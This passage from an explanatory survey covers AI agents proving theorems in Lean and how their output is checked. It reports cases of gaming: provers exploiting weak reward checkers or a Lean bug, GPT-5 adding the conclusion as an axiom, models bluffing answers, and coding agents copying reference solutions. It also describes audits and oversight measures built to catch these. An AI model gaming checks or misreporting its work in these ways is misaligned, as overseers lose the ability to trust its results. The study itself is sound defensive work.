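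## Do agents exploit gaps in the checking to get a pass?

The wrong theorems on ShadowBench were mostly mistranslations. Lean checked the proofs properly, but they proved something other than what Han and colleagues had asked for. An output can also pass because the program that counts successes checks too little. If that program counts every file that compiles, an agent can add an assumption that makes a perfectly translated theorem trivial, and pass without proving it.

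To catch a proof like this, nobody has to compare the theorem with its source. A stricter program is enough.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports nine kinds of shortcut in its own model's proofs. Broadly, a file can change the theorem, assume something the problem doesn't grant, redefine a term so that the same statement is easier to prove, or make Lean skip or relax part of its checking. None of these requires a flaw in the kernel, because Lean can report no errors even when the kernel hasn't accepted a proof of the original theorem from the standard axioms.

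### A pass rate that jumped

Meituan's team trained LongCat-Flash-Prover partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many proofs, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Around step 80, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply, and the team investigated.

The scoring program compiled each file and confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged. It did not check the rest of the file, which the model could edit freely because legitimate proofs often need extra lemmas and definitions. The team wrote a stricter program that inspects the whole file for the nine kinds of shortcut, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. The team then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

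| Checks passed | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the stricter inspection | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The original check ranks the two models in the wrong order. It accepted almost 300 more proofs from the model trained on the flawed reward than from the other model, but 213 fewer of that model's proofs survived inspection. Of the 999 proofs the original check accepted, 71% failed the stricter one. An acceptance rate can be a fair measure of skill until training starts to optimise it, and a sudden jump in the rate is a reason to reread the proofs.

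Confirming that the theorem was unchanged removed only four proofs from the first model's total, because the shortcuts were in the part of the file that nobody checked. The reward had always included the theorem check, so the model was never rewarded for changing the theorem.

After 16 steps of repair, 203 of the model's 702 accepted proofs still failed inspection. Some of these failures may come from habits the model had picked up by step 80. The inspection may also reject some legitimate proofs, because it looks for suspicious code without checking whether the proof depends on it.

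There is often no stricter program for checking translations of problems into Lean. On this task, LongCat-Flash-Prover with tools scored between 97.0% and 100% on seven benchmarks. A translation counted if it compiled and a judge accepted it. The model had up to eight attempts per problem and could consult the same kind of judge while revising. If a judge wrongly accepted 10% of bad translations, and its mistakes were independent, it would have a 57% chance of accepting at least one of eight bad translations of the same problem. The true error rate could therefore be well above the 0% to 3% that these scores suggest.

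### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best-known case is *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which describes two provers from the company DeepSeek, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. During reinforcement learning, each proof earned a reward of 1 if the checking software accepted it and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of 658 Putnam problems, and the small one solved 13 that the large one had missed. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues noted that the small model often used certain library lemmas about the sizes of sets, which the large model didn't use. They credited this technique with some of the small model's extra solutions and printed two of the proofs.

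Lean users found the problem in a day. Jiang (2025) opened a forum thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, when the model came out. In it, Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs relied on a search command and otherwise proved nothing of substance. Pietro Monticone ran them in the version of Lean that DeepSeek had used and confirmed that they were incomplete.

When this search command finds nothing, it leaves a hidden `sorry` behind. Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that Lean's front end, the part that reads the code and reports problems, had a bug. Under certain conditions, the bug kept Lean from warning about the `sorry` and from sending the proof to the kernel. The lemmas that Ren and colleagues had praised helped create those conditions. Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed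 the bug.

Rute first called this a soundness bug, but the mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had never checked these proofs. The kernel's guarantee still held, but DeepSeek's software had reported passes that the guarantee didn't cover.

Rechecking with similar tools doesn't necessarily help. Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs through his own software, using the same version of Lean, and at first reported no issues because his software relied on the warning that the bug suppressed. Monticone then pointed out the incomplete proof.

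The bug made almost no difference to the miniF2F results. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the 438 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek has released and found no `sorry` and no added axioms. (Ren and colleagues had originally claimed 439, so DeepSeek may have withdrawn the bad one.) On the test half of the benchmark, an automated text comparison flagged 15.2% of the formal statements as not matching the English. This measure is crude but came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotators. For this model and benchmark, mistranslated test problems were a much bigger source of misleading passes than the weak check.

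### More attempts, more false passes

The bug had a much larger effect on PutnamBench. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (August 2026) ran the small DeepSeek prover on 659 Putnam problems, using a version of Lean that still had the bug. They had it write complete proofs independently, and also used it in a search that breaks a theorem into subgoals and spends more attempts on the promising ones. For every proof that passed the usual check, they asked Lean which axioms it depended on and removed the proof if it relied on a hidden `sorry`.

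| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Making four times as many independent proof attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five held up in the audit. Extra attempts are harmless only if the kernel checks every proof, and here some proofs passed without that check.

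Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search for the false passes. It produced more of them in total, but it also solved more problems genuinely, and at 128 attempts its share of false passes was about the same as for independent proofs. The search could have raised that share, since it steers towards subgoals whose proofs compile, whether or not those proofs are genuine.

The problem was also specific to one model. The audit removed no proofs by two other small provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and none by DeepSeek's on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, Vamshi and Yang seem right that researchers should audit proofs down to their axioms. The audit takes little effort, and without it the best search result would have been 44 problems instead of 25. Strict re-checking tools such as Comparator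 include this kind of audit.

### What happens without special training

These cases all involve models that developers trained to prove theorems in Lean. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for similar behaviour in two general models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with no further training. Each of the 303 logic problems they used had a few premises in English and a conclusion that was true, false or, in some problems, impossible to settle from the premises. The models wrote the premises as Lean axioms, so they could have added an axiom that wasn't in the problem to make a proof easier.

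Kim and colleagues call an unfaithful translation gaming if it lets a proof compile that would not compile under a faithful translation. Many of the translations they call unfaithful are not gaming, because the errors make the proof harder.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the main set-up, where a model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together and could revise them after an error message. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. When the models were free to choose an answer, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct, and they reported that they couldn't settle the question in 27% to 43% of cases.

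The models were nearly as careful under pressure. Kim and colleagues told them to prove that a conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. After excluding faulty problems from the larger of the two datasets, they found that a model had proved both on at most 4 of its 203 problems. Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough seems to have had some effect. A judge found unfaithful translations behind 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 without it. These numbers are small for 303 problems, two models and three runs of each condition.

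This is good evidence that a capable model doesn't cheat whenever it can. It is weaker evidence that the translations were faithful, because Kim and colleagues mostly looked for wrong answers and contradictory proofs. An unfaithful translation that leads to the right answer can pass both checks, and their judge sometimes missed errors in the cases it did examine.

The results were worse when Kim and colleagues split the task in two. A model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received this translation with instructions to prove the theorem without changing anything. The model could still make changes, but a program recorded any it made.

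GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after failed proof attempts, and usually not in every run of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, but it made more mistakes in the original translation. When the premises didn't settle the question, both models were much more likely to give a definite answer than when they did everything in one step. In the larger dataset, GPT-5 did this in 90 of 207 runs, up from 13, and DeepSeek-R1 in 55, up from 12.

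One problem shows the difference between the models. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise establishes that those Olympics were in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the medal premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the medal premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, so the proof was immediate.

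A program that compares the two files easily catches GPT-5's change. It can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the translation was already wrong when Kim and colleagues locked it. Freezing the statement before the proof starts therefore prevents one kind of false pass, but it doesn't prevent mistranslation.

### Why training may produce what prompting doesn't

Whether an agent finds a gap in the checking depends partly on how many attempts it makes. DeepSeek's training sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems at every step, or 8,192 proofs per step. If a model finds a working shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, an experiment with 909 runs will miss it about nine times out of ten. In training at DeepSeek's scale, the shortcut will appear within a step or two on average, and rewarding it will make it more common.

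GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also compares attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a shortcut always passes, the shortcut will usually score above average.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when this leads to bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program has a bug. If it reports a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward r if the input works. If it calls the program correct, it earns b without any check, because tests can't prove that a program is correct. Let p be the chance that its bug reports succeed. On a program that does have a bug, an honest report earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so as a first approximation honesty should survive when

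pr > b

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run that started above this threshold ended in bluffing. Most that started below it did, although a model that improved quickly enough could still recover. In one set of logic runs just below the threshold, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%.

In Lean, a real proof and an undetected shortcut earn the same reward, so r = b and the condition becomes p > 1, which is impossible. By this reasoning, getting better at real proofs won't keep a prover honest once it regularly produces a shortcut that always works, so the reward has to change. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers that their checker could verify, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest, which fits the improvement after LongCat-Flash-Prover's repair. These were small models on artificial tasks, so the threshold may not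 carry over exactly.

Coding agents show the same effect. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents sometimes copied reference solutions they could access. On one set of tasks, they copied in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward.

Still, training against a checker doesn't always lead to exploits. DeepSeek's large model didn't show the small one's suspicious pattern, and the audit of Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover found no hidden `sorry`. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, though not as part of Kim and colleagues' experiment. Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on whether it happens to try it and whether training rewards it.

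### Does "silent" imply intent?

A hidden error is one that nobody tells the reader about. It doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, so Kim and colleagues define gaming by its outcome.

There is little reason to suspect intentional cheating in DeepSeek's case. The small model had been trained to treat these proofs as correct, and its developers also believed they were. One commenter in Rute's thread argued that any model trained this way will use an exploit it finds, because "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

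Other cases are less clear. In its written reasoning on the medals problem, DeepSeek-R1 noted that its reading of the premise "would make the theorem trivial", but it used that reading anyway. On another problem, it concluded in its reasoning that the question was unsettled and then answered "true". GPT-5, by contrast, answered "uncertain" on the medals problem even though its proof compiled with the added axiom. A program that counted compiled proofs would have recorded a success that the model hadn't claimed.

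Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model can retain information about the correct answer while bluffing. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to predict the correct answers to logic puzzles from the model's internal activity. The classifier still worked after training had made the model bluff. The model was therefore not bluffing only out of ignorance, although this doesn't show that it used the information to mislead. Such a classifier might help developers flag bluffs that the checker can't.

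## What goes wrong in large projects where agents also write the definitions?

A person can check a single translated theorem by reading a few lines of Lean and the Mathlib definitions behind them. When agents formalise a whole textbook or a long proof, they also have to define the objects that Mathlib lacks and then prove hundreds of theorems about them. Each theorem's meaning depends on every definition beneath it, so one bad definition can ruin many theorems whose statements and proofs look fine.

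### How one definition can empty a chapter

Here is an invented example. An agent formalising a chapter on sequences defines what it means for a sequence a to converge to L:

```lean
def ConvergesTo (a : ℕ → ℝ) (L : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε ≥ 0, ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, |a n - L| < ε
```

The first condition should be ε > 0. Because the agent wrote ≥, the definition also covers ε = 0, where it requires a distance smaller than zero. No sequence satisfies that, so every theorem that begins "if a converges to L" is now trivially true, including the squeeze theorem and the uniqueness of limits. The agent can prove each of them in a line or two without any unexpected axioms. Someone who compares the statement of the squeeze theorem with the book will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the definition.

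The mistake shows only when the chapter claims that a particular sequence converges. Under this definition, 1/n does not converge to 0, so the agent will get stuck trying to prove that it does, perhaps a hundred theorems later. Even then, it has no easy way to tell whether the definition is wrong or the proof is just hard.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a side condition on a rule of logic, which appeared at the very end of a long textbook definition. Such conditions usually stop people from concluding that something holds for every object when they have proved it for only one special object. Early checks missed the omission. A later proof then kept failing on the cases that this rule produced, and the agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents that inherit a wrong definition also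 tend to work around it instead of fixing it.

Small error rates also add up in a large project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each definition has a 1% chance of being wrong and that a theorem late in the book depends on 20 of them. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. But a person who reads one widely used definition has checked part of every theorem that depends on it.

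### The combinatorics textbook

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes the $100,000 formalisation of a 500-page combinatorics textbook. The project, which used a system called RepoProver built by the team at Meta, ran into these problems. In one week, about 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 produced 130,000 lines of Lean with about 5,900 declarations, meaning definitions, theorems and lemmas. Some agents drafted the statements and others proved them. Before a change entered the shared code, one reviewing agent had to approve its mathematics and another its engineering.

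Bad definitions got through anyway. In a few early cases, agents defined a complicated map as a placeholder, such as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Agents also defined the same type of partition separately in three chapters. The definitions were equivalent, so nothing was false, but the cleanup briefly produced a fourth copy. One of the old versions stayed because 8,000 lines of code depended on it.

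The worst trouble came from the Bender–Knuth involution, a map that the book takes five pages to define. It acts on tableaux, which are arrays of numbers whose rows never decrease and whose columns strictly increase, and it swaps how many times two consecutive numbers, such as 1 and 2, appear. If a 1 is directly above a 2, both stay the same. In each row, the map swaps the number of remaining 1s with the number of remaining 2s. For example, if every entry in the row 1 2 2 2 is free to change, the row becomes 1 1 1 2.

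Agents defined this map twice, and both definitions were wrong. One left out the rule about pairs. The other included it but changed the rightmost surplus 2s instead of the leftmost, which would turn 1 2 2 2 into 1 2 1 1, a row that decreases. That row still has the correct counts, three 1s and one 2, so a lemma that only counts entries would be true even for this wrong definition.

Other agents proved the lemmas that were true for the broken definitions. Where a lemma was false, they left comments and even counterexamples, but they did not trace the problem to the definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their prompts made this worse by stressing progress on proofs, and that reviewing agents did too by insisting on keeping existing code intact. The researchers stopped the run a few times and had separate agents report in detail on what was blocking each remaining theorem.

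All 340 target theorems and definitions ended up with complete Lean versions. People "manually spot-checked key statements and definitions", but Gloeckle and colleagues don't report how many they read or how many were wrong, so the check gives no error rate. They acknowledge that some unfaithful versions may remain.

Several of the same researchers later built AutoformBot, which formalised 26 textbooks. Ilin and Nugent (2026) report in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* that it produced more than 45,000 declarations. According to Jana and colleagues, its developers call human involvement essential. Neither paper gives an error rate for AutoformBot or the share of its output that people read.

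### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and since 2024 Kevin Buzzard has led a project at Imperial College London to formalise a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude completed a formal proof in eleven days in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens from an internal research model. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

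According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean during the run, the statement of the theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote and proved all the other new statements and checked one another's work on them. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, including Buzzard's. People occasionally offered encouragement or set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A human reviewer also commented on which of Barry Mazur's arguments the proof had followed.

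Jana and colleagues say instead that mathematicians supplied the formal target statements. They may have been thinking of the usual procedure on Prove2Me, the platform the agents used. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that a person normally has to confirm a project's main theorem, the definitions it rests on and its milestone lemmas, one by one, before agents start proving. Anthropic describes no such step for the Fermat run, and its account is the first-hand one.

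The final theorem is nevertheless about as safe as a formal theorem can be. After the run, Anthropic recompiled every proof outside the platform, then built them all as one project. Comparator then confirmed that the theorem matches a reference statement that uses only Mathlib, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof.

None of the agents' own definitions appear in the statement, so a mistake in one of them cannot weaken it. The proof builds an elliptic curve from a supposed counterexample. One part shows that the curve is modular, which roughly means that it matches a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Another part shows that this would require a modular form that doesn't exist. If an agent had defined "modular" so loosely that every curve qualified, the first part would have been easy, but the second would have been false and impossible to prove. Both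 parts can be proved only if the definition is accurate enough for this argument.

### False lemmas and restricted theorems

The agents wrote some false statements. Before starting on a proof, they usually had other agents check that the statement was true as written, which caught several mistakes. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement in one branch of the proof. The agents corrected it and finished the branch in under three hours.

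The reviewing agents also made mistakes. On the last morning, one of them approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. About an hour and a half before the proof was finished that evening, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer had reasoned that if two maps f and g into a curve-like object agree after multiplication by a number r, then f = g. This is wrong in general, because adding to g a nonzero point that multiplication by r sends to zero gives a different map that still agrees with g after multiplication by r. Anthropic gives examples of such mistakes but no count.

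The kernel would have blocked the proof from relying on any of these lemmas, because nobody can prove a false statement, so they could only waste time. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case on Prove2Me, in which one agent built a proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

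A lemma that is true but weaker than its name suggests is harder to notice, and the Fermat proof has some. Its versions of the theorems named after Mazur, Ribet, Wiles and Langlands–Tunnell cover only the cases that the argument needs. Anthropic warns in the project's documentation that none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". This doesn't undermine the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would matter to someone who reused one of these results and assumed from its name that it was the general theorem.

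Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude answered that the files are very repetitive. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. The proof is also fragile. After an upgrade to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 main proof files (19%) needed individual repairs.

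Buzzard is more optimistic. He says in Anthropic's announcement that the proof's many layers show that AI formalisations are now robust enough to build on. Thousands of later proofs support his view because they used the agents' early definitions successfully, but they tested only the properties that this proof needed. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also says that the formalisation faithfully follows the early literature. This is encouraging, but it does not establish how many statements are correct.

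According to Anthropic's documentation, the code "has not been refereed as mathematics". Anthropic does not report that people compared any sample of the 29,511 theorems with their sources, so the theorems have no measured error rate.

### An expert reads every definition

An earlier and much smaller formalisation by Claude did get a full review. It proves Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry about the cohomology groups of a space. These groups record how local information on the space fits together, and the theorem says they are zero in every degree above the space's dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions so that the agent could not make the theorem trivial with its own. They gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow, and by early April 2026 it had produced about 5,000 lines without a `sorry`.

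One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reading the result as if it were a contribution to a library. The proof had the right overall structure, but the expert judged that the agent had done only one of its 62 definitions properly. That definition extends an existing Mathlib construction from open sets to closed sets, so the agent probably had an example to copy.

The other 61 definitions weren't serious enough to call errors, since the main theorem doesn't mention them and the kernel checked every proof that uses them, but the expert complained that they were hard to build on. Some were too narrow, such as a construction that the agent defined only for sheaves of abelian groups although it makes sense much more generally. Others duplicated Mathlib or each other. One had a long name that mentions cohomology and filtered colimits, but it was equivalent to `sheafSections`,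 a simple notion already in Mathlib. A name like that can mislead a reader who doesn't open the definition, just as a restricted theorem with a famous name can.

Ilin and Nugent turned the review into a checklist, and Claude and Codex worked through it for two weeks. The same expert then read the code again. The agents had made every change to a theorem statement that the expert had specifically requested. For example, they had generalised several theorems from a special kind of short exact sequence to any short exact sequence. But when the expert asked them to find further theorems to generalise, they found almost none that mattered.

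The agents also struggled to build interfaces, meaning small sets of lemmas that let people use a definition without looking inside it. When asked to build an interface for cohomology, they added a new lemma whenever a later proof needed it, and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines. The file did make the later proofs cleaner. The interface for the dimension of a space, a simpler notion, came out much better. The definitions did not noticeably improve.

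This is one expert's opinion of a single project that the expert helped to run, and the models were older than the one behind the Fermat proof. Still, a person read all of the output, which is rare. The results suggest that agents respond well to requests such as "remove this assumption", where anyone can check the result, and much less well to requests for good definitions, whose quality depends on how people will use them later.

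### An audit of three textbook projects

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, measured faithfulness across whole projects. Ilin is one of their co-authors. They first built an agent system, which they call OpenMath, and ran it on a textbook about solving differential equations numerically, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. Of the book's 175 statements, 84 ended up with complete Lean proofs and another 12 with a Lean statement but an unfinished proof. (Elsewhere in the paper, Meek and colleagues count no `sorry` in the project at all.)

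They then audited OpenMath alongside RepoProver and M2F. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had used M2F to turn 479 pages of analysis textbooks into about 154,000 lines of Lean. For each statement, DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether the Lean version implied the textbook version. If it didn't, the audit counted the statement as different from its source.

| | OpenMath | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
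| Statements judged | 95 | 1,864 | 1,438 |
| Judged different from the source | 40 (42%) | 463 (25%) | 253 (18%) |
| Remaining `sorry`s | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Added axioms | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Proofs replaceable by one Mathlib result | 2% | 5% | 4% |

Many of the differences make a theorem weaker. The most common one in the sample that people checked was an incomplete translation, such as a Lean version that defines only one of the three quantities in a textbook definition. Agents also added assumptions. One theorem in the book has no condition on the size of a matrix, but its Lean version assumes a bound named `h_norm_obligation`, which suggests that the agent assumed what it was supposed to prove. Another theorem covers square matrices of every size n, but the agent proved it only for n = 1 to 7, separately for each size.

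The judge's figures are probably too high. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of OpenMath's 95 statements by hand, 10 that the judge had accepted and 10 that it had rejected. They agreed with all 10 acceptances and 8 of the rejections. In the other two cases, the judge had misread a standard Mathlib convention. One of the 8 rejections they upheld also looks doubtful, because the agent seems to have removed an unnecessary assumption from an identity, which makes the theorem stronger. If 7 or 8 in 10 rejections are right, about 30% to 34% of OpenMath's statements differ from the book.

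The correction matters more for RepoProver. In the OpenMath sample, the judge wrongly rejected roughly 13% of the faithful statements. If it was equally strict with RepoProver, only about 6% of that project's statements are wrong, and the other rejections are false alarms. If the doubtful identity also counts as a false alarm, the judge's strictness could explain all 253 rejections. These estimates are rough because they rest on 20 statements from a different book.

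A second method gave nearly the same totals. One model translated each Lean statement back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the translation with the original, judging 40% of OpenMath's statements and 19% of RepoProver's to be different. But the two methods often flagged different statements. The published agreement rates imply that only about 27% of OpenMath's statements and 8% of RepoProver's were flagged by both methods.

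Meek and colleagues think OpenMath did worse than RepoProver because Mathlib covers so little of OpenMath's subject. That is plausible, since agents have to write more definitions when the library lacks them. But RepoProver also had far more agents and reviewed every change, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

For all but 30 of its 1,864 statements, the audit behind M2F's 25% figure compared the Lean code with a description that M2F itself had written, rather than with the textbooks. If M2F misread the book, the description and the code could contain the same mistake and still match. It is also unclear how much of M2F's output people read. Gloeckle and colleagues describe M2F as requiring human review of every theorem statement, while Meek and colleagues mention only limited spot checks.

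The audit found less duplication than the Fermat files might suggest. Lean's search command could replace only 2% to 5% of the proofs with a single Mathlib result. Meek and colleagues also found that when a textbook result depends on an earlier one, the Lean version names the earlier result in only 48% of cases for OpenMath and 45% for RepoProver. Little of this appears to be repeated work. In 24 of the 30 missing links they examined, the proof used a Mathlib lemma instead, and only 4 were independent proofs.

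### How much reading an error rate would take

Nobody can read projects of this size the way Ilin and Nugent's expert did. That expert read about 5,000 lines in a week, and at that pace one person would need about forty years to read the Fermat proof, even without the 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

Estimating an error rate takes much less reading. If a person reads 300 statements chosen at random and finds no errors, the true rate is very probably below 1%. For the Fermat proof, 300 statements is about one theorem in a hundred. Each statement would take longer to check than its length suggests, because the reader also has to check the definitions it depends on. Human reviewers disagree too often to confirm a rate as low as 1%, but a sample of 300 would easily be enough to distinguish 6% from 18%, which the audit of RepoProver could not do.

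A random sample of theorems will probably miss a bad definition that only a few of them use. It would also make sense to read the definitions, starting with the ones that the most theorems depend on. In the invented chapter on sequences, a reader who started with those definitions would have found the mistake in the first two lines.

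## Which oversight requirements change the error rates, and by how much?

A project can read a sample of finished work to see how many errors it contains. It can also try to keep errors out by requiring an agent's output to pass certain checks before accepting it. The table lists six such requirements, but researchers have tested few of them against a control group.

| Requirement | Blocks | Lets through | Tested against a control? |
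|---|---|---|---|
| Clean re-check with an axiom audit | Unfinished proofs, added axioms, altered theorems | Statements that were wrong from the start | Yes, on the same proofs |
| Statement frozen by a separate agent | Swapping the theorem for an easier one | Mistakes by the agent that wrote the statement | Only on short logic problems |
| Attempt to prove the negation | False statements | True statements that claim too little | No |
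| Review by another model | Many mistranslations | Mistakes the reviewer shares or overlooks | On single theorems, not whole projects |
| Training reward for the right meaning | A habit of proving some other theorem | Whatever the automatic comparison misses | Partly, since other things changed too |
| Human approval of statements and definitions | Any error the approver notices | Any error the approver overlooks | No |

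### Re-checking the proof from scratch

Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for high-stakes proofs, matters most when many agents search at once. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built at Amazon Web Services around Anthropic's model Fable 5. Its main agent hands lemmas and alternative strategies to sub-agents, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 of them. The system does not rely on the agents' own reports of success. Comparator recompiles the finished file with a read-only copy of Lean and lists the axioms, and the system accepts the proof only if the theorem is unchanged, no `sorry` remains and every axiom is on an approved list. Under this rule, EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 Putnam problems.

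The audit's effect depends on the prover. Vamshi and Yang's audit removed 31% to 44% of the small DeepSeek prover's passes on Putnam problems but none of the passes of two other small provers. At Meituan, a stricter inspection rejected 71% of the proofs that one training run had counted as successes. These are the cleanest comparisons available for any of the six requirements, because the researchers counted the same proofs before and after each check.

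An audit also shows which theorems in a large project are fully proved. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* reports proofs for 86% of the theorems and lemmas that its agents formalised from a logic textbook, but fully machine-verified proofs for only 81 of 145 (56%). The first figure probably also counts theorems whose own proofs are finished but depend on an unproved lemma. Lean's list of the axioms behind each theorem identifies these immediately.

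No audit of this kind can detect a wrong statement, because Comparator takes the statement in the trusted file as given.

### Statements the prover cannot change

An agent that writes the theorems it has to prove can make its own job easier. Ganguly and colleagues separate these tasks in a second system, AEGIS, which produces test problems about computer programs. One agent writes a solution to a programming puzzle in the language Rust, and a translation tool converts the program into Lean. The researchers run both versions on the same inputs. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 passed every stage. Another agent reads the puzzle and the Lean program and writes theorems about it, and a filter discards duplicates and trivial claims. AEGIS freezes the remaining theorems before giving them to EasyProver.

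This produced 11,533 candidate theorems. Ganguly and colleagues tried EasyProver on 2,000 that the writing agent had meant to be true. With 30 minutes for each, it proved 1,054, left 943 unresolved and did not attempt the other three, so it refuted none. A testing tool had already removed statements for which it could find a counterexample.

That is reassuring about false statements but gives little evidence about weak ones. A theorem may state only that a program always finishes without an error, which can be true even if the program returns the wrong answer. EasyProver proved 84.1% of the theorems about edge cases but only 31.0% of those categorized as explicit contracts, which presumably specify more of what the program must do. Ganguly and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,054 proved theorems describe a puzzle's whole task.

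They also suggest using AEGIS for training, which could bring the original problem back. The writing agent would earn a reward when the prover confirms a theorem it meant to be true and nothing when a theorem is unresolved, so easy theorems would tend to earn more reward than hard ones. They haven't tried this. They also haven't tested any part of EasyProver separately, so the benefit of having a separate agent write the statements is unknown.

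Kim and colleagues' logic experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test. Locking the translation before the proof exposed the axioms GPT-5 had added but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, so somebody still has to check the locked translation before the proving starts.

### Trying to prove the opposite

An agent that fails to prove a theorem usually can't tell whether the theorem is hard or false. Having it also try to prove the negation sometimes settles the question. EasyProver routinely tries both. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof obligations from software verification, it proved 588 and refuted 9 that would otherwise have looked like failures of the prover.

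The logic textbook project made such attacks part of its workflow. Before agents proved anything that depended on a new declaration, other agents searched for a counter-proof or a strange object that satisfied the definition. If an attack succeeded, the agents repaired the faulty definition or statement and redid the proofs that used it. They also ran a check in the opposite direction, because the easiest way to repair a false theorem is to change its statement without reporting the change.

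These attacks missed the side condition mentioned in the last section, which belongs to a rule for proving that something holds for every object. Write Γ ⊢ A for "A follows from the assumptions Γ". The rule lets you pass

from Γ ⊢ P(y) to Γ ⊢ ∀x P(x),

provided that y doesn't appear in Γ. If nothing has been assumed about y, then whatever holds for y holds for everything. The agent left the condition out. Since P(y) ⊢ P(y) is always valid, the faulty rule then gives P(y) ⊢ ∀x P(x). Taking P to mean "is prime", we could conclude from the primality of 7 that every number is prime.

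A rule like this is part of a definition, which is neither true nor false, so it has no negation to prove. But any later theorem saying that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood is false. Trying to disprove such a theorem could have exposed the mistake, but the agent kept trying to finish a proof until a human expert traced the problem to the rule.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* doesn't report how many false statements the attacks caught. In principle, they can't catch a true statement that is weaker than intended, such as the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped.

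### One guard at a time

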